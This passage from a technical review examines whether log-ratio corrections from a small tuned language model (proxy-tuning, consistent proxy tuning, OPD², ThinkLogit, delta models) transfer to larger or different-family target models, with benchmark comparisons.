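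Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows why the choice of source pair matters. When they trained the 7B base on the whole change from Qwen2-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, including supervised training, its Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. When they first gave both sizes supervised training and then transferred only the preference training, the 7B model's score rose from 5.3 to 29.0. This fits the distinction between replacement and reweighting, since the first log-ratio includes much more replacement. But the 7B targets also differed, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the small gain in the first case to the target's lack of supervised training, which would have taught it useful material. They did not test transfer across architectures.

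*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (OPD²; Heo, Hwang et al., 2026) returns to training on the target's own responses, but uses a larger source model and no KL penalty. Without a penalty, the target would maximize its reward by putting all its probability at each prefix on the token with the highest log-ratio, even if that token was unlikely under every model. OPD² therefore adds a gate. After subtracting the average reward at each prefix, it updates a token only if the log-ratio and the imitation signal, which pulls the target toward the tuned source model, would move the token's probability in the same direction. When the target matches the tuned source model, the imitation signal is zero and training stops.

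The gate compares the target directly with t_S, so it brings back some of the source's preferences. In an ablation with Qwen3-1.7B, removing the gate raised the average mathematics score from 54.6 to 55.8 in non-thinking mode and lowered it from 62.7 to 61.5 in thinking mode. Replacing the log-ratio with the imitation signal lowered the scores to 50.5 and 57.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from the log-ratio, at least over the 100 steps of training. A longer run might depend more on the gate.

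With Gemma 4 models as both source and target, the method raised the mathematics average from 60.6 to 67.8 but lowered the code average from 55.2 to 49.5. Imitation did worse on both, averaging 58.9 in mathematics and 36.9 in code. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) later applied OPD² to mathematics tests in three languages and found substantial gains in all three, though imitation also helped in each.

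### Moving between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

The evidence across model families is narrower than it looks. Feng and colleagues count R1-Distill and Qwen3 as two families, but DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models in these experiments by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models. Nemotron-1.5B also descends from Qwen2.5. The experiments do cross from one generation of base models to the next, but the same developer made both, and their pretraining text may overlap a good deal.

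Fu and colleagues tested the method across model generations by training Qwen3-8B on the log-ratio between Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B's average mathematics score rose from 17.3 to 52.5, compared with 44.1 for imitation and 45.2 for the Skywork model itself.

Qwen2.5-7B is an indirect ancestor of the Skywork model. Fu and colleagues describe the steps between them as post-training with several datasets and methods. Skywork's developers started from R1-Distill-7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further pretraining on mathematics. The log-ratio therefore combines the effects of continued pretraining, supervised training on a larger model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning. The first two steps are close to replacement, so the result shows that a log-ratio can be useful well outside the ideal case, but not how well a single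 step of reinforcement learning transfers from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

The same research group found a clear failure in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues tuned Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning and used the log-ratio between the tuned and original models to train six targets. They then repeated the training with Qwen2.5-3B in the denominator instead of the original Qwen3-4B. The table shows the change in the average score on eight mathematics tests, in points.

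| Target | Denominator: Qwen3-4B | Denominator: Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +17.55 | +17.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | +26.88 | +28.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | +26.84 | +29.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.74 | +6.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.05 | +2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.44 | +5.76 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.74 points from a starting score of only 1.79, leaving it near zero, and it lost 6.4 points on code. Other Qwen3 log-ratios also failed on the Qwen2.5 targets, with changes between −2.46 and +2.72 points. Network size doesn't explain these failures, since the Skywork model, which has the same Qwen2.5 ancestor, scores 43.9 on these tests.

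A difference in pretraining text can't be the whole explanation either. That difference is the same in both directions, yet transfer from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 worked and transfer from Qwen3 to Qwen2.5 did not. Perhaps Qwen3 targets already write the kind of reasoning that the log-ratio rewards, at least occasionally, and Qwen2.5 targets rarely do. This would matter because training on a target's own responses can strengthen only what the target writes. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on its training problems while its validation score stayed near zero, so the reward changed the model in a way that didn't generalise.

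Changing the denominator helped every Qwen2.5 target, but the change is partly a return to imitating the tuned Qwen3 model. Using Qwen2.5-3B as the denominator adds the difference between the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 bases to the reward, the kind of term Fu and colleagues set out to remove. For a Qwen2.5 target, the new denominator is close to b_T, so the reward is close to log t_S − log b_T, the reward for imitation. Imitation makes sense when the source is much better than the target, as it was here. The Qwen2.5 targets still gained far less than the Qwen3 targets.

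Wu and colleagues conclude that the KL distance between the denominator and the target base doesn't predict success. Their counterexamples in these tests come from runs with Qwen2.5-3B as the denominator, where Qwen3 targets improved despite distances above 1. When the denominator was the tuned model's true parent, every target at a distance of up to 0.12 gained at least 9.8 points, and those at 0.34 or more gained at most 1.5. Distance may therefore predict success when the denominator is the true parent. But all the close targets were Qwen3 models and all the distant ones were Qwen2.5 models, so this experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of model generation.

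In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen3 targets improved despite low token overlap with the tuned source model. But Wu and colleagues, using a tuned Qwen3-1.7B source, found that overlap rose steadily in the Qwen3 target that improved and stayed flat in the Qwen2.5 targets that didn't. Rising overlap may be a useful sign of progress when the source and target produce text in similar styles, but improvement doesn't always require it.

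### Evidence from other developers' models

In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from outside the Qwen lineage. Their log-ratio compares a large and a small post-trained model from the same family, rather than a tuned model and its base. For the main tests, they divided the probabilities of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by those of Qwen3.5-0.8B. To score targets with other vocabularies, they matched stretches of text that begin and end at the same place in both tokenizations and averaged the token log-probabilities within each stretch.

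Imitation hardly benefited from a better source in another family. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 16.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B, but the Qwen3-4B targets that imitated them ended up only 0.1 points apart. On 70% of the matched stretches, imitating even the weak 0.8B model would have pushed the target in the same direction as imitating the 35B model. Most of the signal's direction therefore reflected what the Qwen3.5 models had in common, not what made the large one better.

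Gu and colleagues then compared the log-ratio with imitation on three targets. Each target began with supervised training on answers from the 35B model. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Target | After supervised training | Imitation | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.1-3B | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |

IBM's Granite4.1-3B also reached 26.6 when trained with a pair of Mistral models, compared with 24.1 for imitation. In another test on Granite, Gu and colleagues gradually added the difference between the small Qwen3.5 model and the target back into the reward. Accuracy fell steadily, and most of the advantage over imitation disappeared. The penalty stayed the same, so this test isolates the effect of the added term better than the comparison between separate methods.

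Wu and colleagues gained only 3.4 points when they trained Qwen3-8B on the log-ratio between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, but their models had received no extra training for the task. The larger Qwen3.5 model differs from the smaller one in acquired skills as well as size, so the log-ratio between them can contain more of the improvement that the target needs.

The supervised training may have made the transfer easier. Training each target on the large source model's answers moved it toward the text on which the source pair's probabilities are most reliable. That could reduce the mismatch before the log-ratio is applied, but it also gives the target some of the source's tendencies. Gu and colleagues used this first stage to reduce differences in style, format and length, and every comparison between imitation and the log-ratio started after it. The experiment therefore does not show how well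 the log-ratio would train an unrelated base that had not been trained on the source model's answers.

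## Can the small model be tuned so that its log-ratio transfers better?

Most of the experiments so far used a source model tuned without regard to the target. A developer who does the fine-tuning can instead train the small model using the target's probabilities, the target's answers or another base model.

### Putting the target in the loss

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, point out that ordinary training improves the small model alone, while proxy-tuning uses it in combination with two others. Their method, consistent proxy tuning, computes the loss on the combination. For each example with the correct answer y\*, it minimises

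−log softmax[ s_tS + s_bT − s_bS ](y\*)

and changes only the weights of t_S. Since t_S starts as a copy of b_S, the combination starts as b_T. Training therefore begins from the target's own predictions, as direct tuning does, but only the small network can change.

The loss is lowest when t_S × b_T / b_S, after renormalising, equals the distribution p\* of the demonstrations. Solving for the log-ratio gives

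log t_S − log b_S = log p\* − log b_T + constant

Ordinary supervised training would give the log-ratio log p\* − log b_S. The new log-ratio replaces the small model's prior with the target's, which direct tuning would have to remove. In the earlier three-token example, the log-ratio of token 3 drops from 0 to −2.2, and EFT gives the token the correct 10% instead of 51%. The change also corrects for a difference in spread. If the target favours a token 9 to 1 and the small base favours it only 3 to 1, the log-ratio now removes the 9-to-1 preference.

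Consistent proxy tuning also corrects spurious ratios more strongly. The loss pushes down a wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability in the output being scored. In the example where a ratio of 100 lifted a token from 1% to 50%, ordinary training scores the small model's output, which gives the token a probability of 0.01%. Consistent proxy tuning scores the combined output, which gives it 50%, so the push is about 5,000 times as strong. The loss makes this correction only at prefixes in the demonstrations, so it doesn't help if the target later writes text that takes the small models outside their effective support.

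Tuning the log-ratio for one target base b_T makes it less reusable. On a different target base b_U, the output is proportional to p\* × b_U / b_T, which is exact only if b_U and b_T agree up to a constant factor. Even on the small base, the new log-ratio would give token 3 about 1% instead of 10%. Each new target requires another training run and the target's logits for every training example. He et al. note that a program can compute these logits once and store them.

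He and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B for six tasks with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They then used the tuned model to steer Llama-2-13B. One of the six tasks, ARC-Challenge, consists of difficult school science questions.

| Llama-2 model | Mean of six tests | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, untuned | 54.9 | 53.9 |
| 7B, tuned | 70.6 | 47.2 |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 70.6 | 50.2 |
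| 13B, consistent proxy tuning | 73.0 | 55.9 |
| 13B, directly tuned | 76.5 | 66.2 |

On average, proxy-tuning did no better than the small tuned model, while consistent proxy tuning closed about 40% of the gap between that model and direct tuning. On ARC-Challenge, proxy-tuning did worse than the untuned target. Consistent proxy tuning's new loss improved on the untuned score, but by only about a sixth as much as direct tuning did.

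The loss has the right optimum, so the remaining gap probably reflects what a small network can learn. The limit is clearer in an image experiment where a small CLIP model corrected a larger one. Consistent proxy tuning scored 77.5% on identifying flowers, compared with 95.4% for direct tuning.

He and colleagues also varied the weight on s_bT − s_bS, both in training and in use. Accuracy was usually best when the two weights were similar. On ARC-Challenge, a model trained with a weight of 0.2 and used with a weight of 2 scored 32.1, far below the untuned target. A log-ratio fitted to one combination can greatly reduce accuracy in another, which is a reason not to move it to a new target without testing.

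### How much of the target the small model needs to see

In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on four pairs of models. The scores are averages over 11 tests with very short answers, such as a letter or "yes".

| Source and target | Target, untuned | Source, tuned | Proxy-tuning | Consistent proxy tuning | Target, directly tuned |
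|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B to 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| R1-Distill, 14B to 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 94.1 |

Proxy-tuning scored below the fully fine-tuned source model every time, and with Qwen3 it also scored below the untuned target. Source models tuned with LoRA scored lower than the fully fine-tuned ones, but proxy-tuning still scored below them with Mistral and Qwen3. Both models in each pair come from the same family, and the two Mistral models have the same number of parameters, so a loss can occur without a change of developer or a difference in size.

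Xie, Wan and colleagues wanted to query the target less often, since a company may charge for each query. They queried it on about 1% of the training examples, chosen to differ from one another, and fit a Gaussian process to the answers. This is a statistical model that predicts a value for a new input from similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Its predictions replaced the target's logits in the loss, but when the uncertainty was high, the program queried the target instead. The averages were 86.9, 87.2, 92.1 and 92.5, about as good as when the target was queried for every example.

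On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, performance held up with only 2 queries for 8,551 training examples, although the predicted logits then had almost none of the target's detail. For a yes-or-no question, the small model may need only a rough estimate of which answer the target tends to favour. If so, log-ratios trained this way may be less specific to one target than the formula suggests, at least for short answers. In open-ended writing, the target's preferences vary across thousands of tokens and from one prefix to the next, so two queries would probably not be enough.

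The benefit also depended on the amount of training data. When Xie, Wan and colleagues cut the Llama-2 training sets to between 100 and 12,000 examples, ordinary proxy-tuning averaged 72.5 and their method 72.9, compared with 66.6 for the tuned 7B model. With so few examples, the tuned model may have stayed close enough to its base for the ordinary log-ratio to work, or it may have been weak enough for the target model to improve on it considerably.

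Another option is to avoid using the target's probabilities. *KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) trains the small model on knowledge and reasoning elicited from the large model as text. This suits closed models whose developers don't reveal probabilities, but it replaces the log-ratio instead of making it transfer better.

### Training with an intermediate model

Sometimes the developer can't query the target during training, for example because the data must stay on a user's phone. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) addresses this case. According to its abstract, proxy-tuning can do worse than either the target or the small tuned model alone when the two models' pretrained knowledge differs significantly.

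On a question with two possible answers, the EFT formula does worse than both the tuned source model and the target exactly when the source base gives the right answer a higher probability than either of them does. Suppose the source base gives it 80%, the tuned source model 75% and the target 50%. EFT then gives it only 43%, because tuning slightly lowered the small model's probability for the right answer and the log-ratio applies the same reduction in odds to the target.

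The paper's remedy is to guide the small model's tuning with an intermediate model. Compared with proxy-tuning, this raised accuracy after transfer by up to 5% and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points across language modelling, topic classification and question answering. These are the largest gains, so typical gains may be much smaller.

The abstract doesn't specify the form of the guidance. If the intermediate model b_I took the target's place in the loss of consistent proxy tuning, the log-ratio would become log p\* − log b_I plus a constant, and the output on the target would be proportional to p\* × b_T / b_I. The prior would remain in the reward, but the error would depend on how much the intermediate base differs from the target. In the three-token example, an intermediate base that averages the other two would lower token 3's probability from 51% to 20%, while the correct value is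 10%. This would help only if the intermediate model resembled the target more than the source base does, and the developer would have to judge that without querying the target.

### Training on both models' answers

If a developer can read the target's answers but can't use its logits in training, they can turn those answers into preference data. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* does this for ThinkLogit, its method for making a large model reason at length. The target is Qwen2.5-32B, and the tuned source model is R1-Distill-1.5B. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-1.5B by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 800,000 examples of long reasoning. Plain ThinkLogit adds the source pair's log-ratio to the target in the usual way.

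A second version, ThinkLogit-DPO, first trains the small model further with direct preference optimization on 10,000 pairs. Each pair has a correct answer from either the small model or the target and a wrong answer from the other. Training the small model on text that the target writes should reduce prefix-level mismatch. But the loss doesn't include b_T, so it has no term that removes the source base's prior from the log-ratio.

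On five mathematics and science tests, the target averaged 32.3 alone and the small model averaged 32.5. ThinkLogit raised the target to 40.2, a relative gain of 24.5%, and ThinkLogit-DPO raised it to 41.7, a gain of 29.1%. In the paper's July 2025 version, the gains were 26% and 29% on four mathematics tests. R1-Distill-32B, which DeepSeek made by tuning the 32B model directly on 800,000 examples, averaged 57.2. The two methods therefore closed about 32% and 38% of the gap between the target and R1-Distill-32B.

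The paper's higher figure of 77% uses another directly tuned model, s1.1-32B. The paper lists that model's average as 44.5, but its five scores average 50.5, which would lower the share to about half.

Most of the gain came from the plain log-ratio, and the choice of preference pairs mattered. AMC23, one of the five tests, has 40 competition problems.

| Further training of the small model | Score on AMC23 |
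|---|---|
| None (plain ThinkLogit) | 62.2 |
| Preferences, pairs from both models | 63.7 |
| Preferences, pairs from the small model only | 58.8 |
| Supervised, target's correct answers | 44.7 |
| Supervised, small model's correct answers | 55.6 |

Only the mixed pairs improved on plain ThinkLogit, and by less than one problem. Supervised training on the target's answers left the combination well below the untuned target's 57.2. If the small model learned to copy the target perfectly, t_S would equal b_T and the EFT output would be proportional to b_T² / b_S, which counts the target's preferences twice. So making the tuned source model resemble the target doesn't make its log-ratio fit the target. This training also taught the small model to write short answers, although the purpose was to transfer long reasoning.

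Decoding settings had larger effects than preference training. ThinkLogit lets the target write the first 100 tokens alone, because applying the log-ratio from the start caused repetition. In the July version, removing this delay lowered the AMC23 score from 62.2 to 50.9. Reducing the log-ratio's coefficient from 1 to 0.5 lowered the score to 36.6, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the score to 41.9. These sharp drops suggest that a coefficient chosen for one target could fail badly on another.

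The preference-trained model still helped targets whose answers it had not been trained on. On Qwen2.5-72B, it again did better than plain ThinkLogit. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has a different developer and vocabulary, plain ThinkLogit raised the AMC23 score from 53.8 to 55.8, and ThinkLogit-DPO raised it to 59.3. These gains are about one and two problems out of 40, so they are encouraging but weak evidence of transfer across model families.

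The researchers combined the Llama and Qwen vocabularies by matching each token to the one with the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest single-character changes. The program builds this list of matches once, before generating any text. The rule can pair unrelated words, such as "ultimate" and "estimate", an example given by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *Cross-model Control*. They consider only pairs in which one token begins with the other, then choose the closest, which matches "ultimate" with "ultimately".

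### One small network for several targets

*Cross-model Control* trains a single small network for many target models, whereas consistent proxy tuning fits the log-ratio to one. The justification is the observation that fine-tuning makes similar-looking changes to different models' logits. The more similar these changes are, the closer EFT should come to direct tuning.

Wu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on the same 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4. They asked the models what causes the northern lights and plotted how much fine-tuning had changed the log-probability of the 100 most likely tokens at each position. When they sorted the tokens by one model's changes, another model's changes followed much the same order.

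They then measured similarity on 50 prompts with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on how far one collection of points must move to match another. For comparison, they fine-tuned one model of each pair on GSM8K math problems instead.

| Models compared | Same fine-tuning data | Different fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 3.52 |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B | 1.05 | 4.76 |
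| Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B | 0.75 | 3.38 |

The fine-tuning data made much more difference than the choice of base, and one of the two cross-family distances was nearly as small as the one within Llama-2. But the divergence is based on the closest match between two collections, so it can be small even if the same token didn't change by the same amount at the same position. It also doesn't show whether a difference falls on a token that matters, and a large error on one name or number would hardly affect an average over whole vocabularies.

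The method trains a 110-million-parameter network, the delta model, together with a frozen Llama-2-7B. The loss has the same form as in portable reward tuning, so at the optimum the correction still contains Llama-2-7B's prior. The delta model then works with other target models, and training requires no access to them. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model. For proxy-tuning, the source pair was the same size as the delta model.

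| Target | Untuned | Proxy-tuning | Delta model | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (used in training) | 4.2 | 8.5 | 30.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.3 | 10.5 | 39.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.6 | 8.6 | 49.8 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | not tested | 33.3 | 79.9 |

The delta model achieved 41% of direct tuning's gain on its own training base, 48% on Llama-2-13B and 36% on Mistral-7B. Most of the shortfall therefore existed before any transfer, probably because the network is so small. The share was only five percentage points lower on Mistral than on the training base, even though Mistral has a different vocabulary. The improvement over proxy-tuning shows how much it can help to train a tiny network alongside a capable base, so that it learns only the correction and doesn't have to learn to answer alone.

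Another experiment used the delta model to make chat models forget invented authors that every model had first learned about from the same text. The deletion transferred almost perfectly to Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. But the overlap between Llama-2-13B's answers about real authors and the correct answers fell from 0.89 to 0.77, whereas direct tuning lowered it only to 0.87. The correction thus worked best on knowledge that the researchers had given to every model and did more damage to other knowledge.

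Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, likewise train a separate network on a small base model and reuse it on others. They report that it transfers across model sizes, to models with continued pretraining, and across model families with different vocabularies. They also look for ways to keep the network from overfitting to the base model used in training, which could happen even when average logit changes are similar.

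The similarity that Wu, Sun and colleagues measured is compatible with the failures that motivated intermediate proxy tuning. Under replacement, the log-ratios of two bases are similar wherever the bases already agree. Bases of 7 to 13 billion parameters probably agree on most tokens of an ordinary English explanation, but they may disagree about a recent event or a specialised subject, where the same fine-tuning would have to correct them differently. Even in *Cross-model Control*, the log-ratio of the tiny source pair lowered Llama-2-70B's win rate by three points, and neither model in that comparison was among those whose logit changes the researchers had found to be similar.
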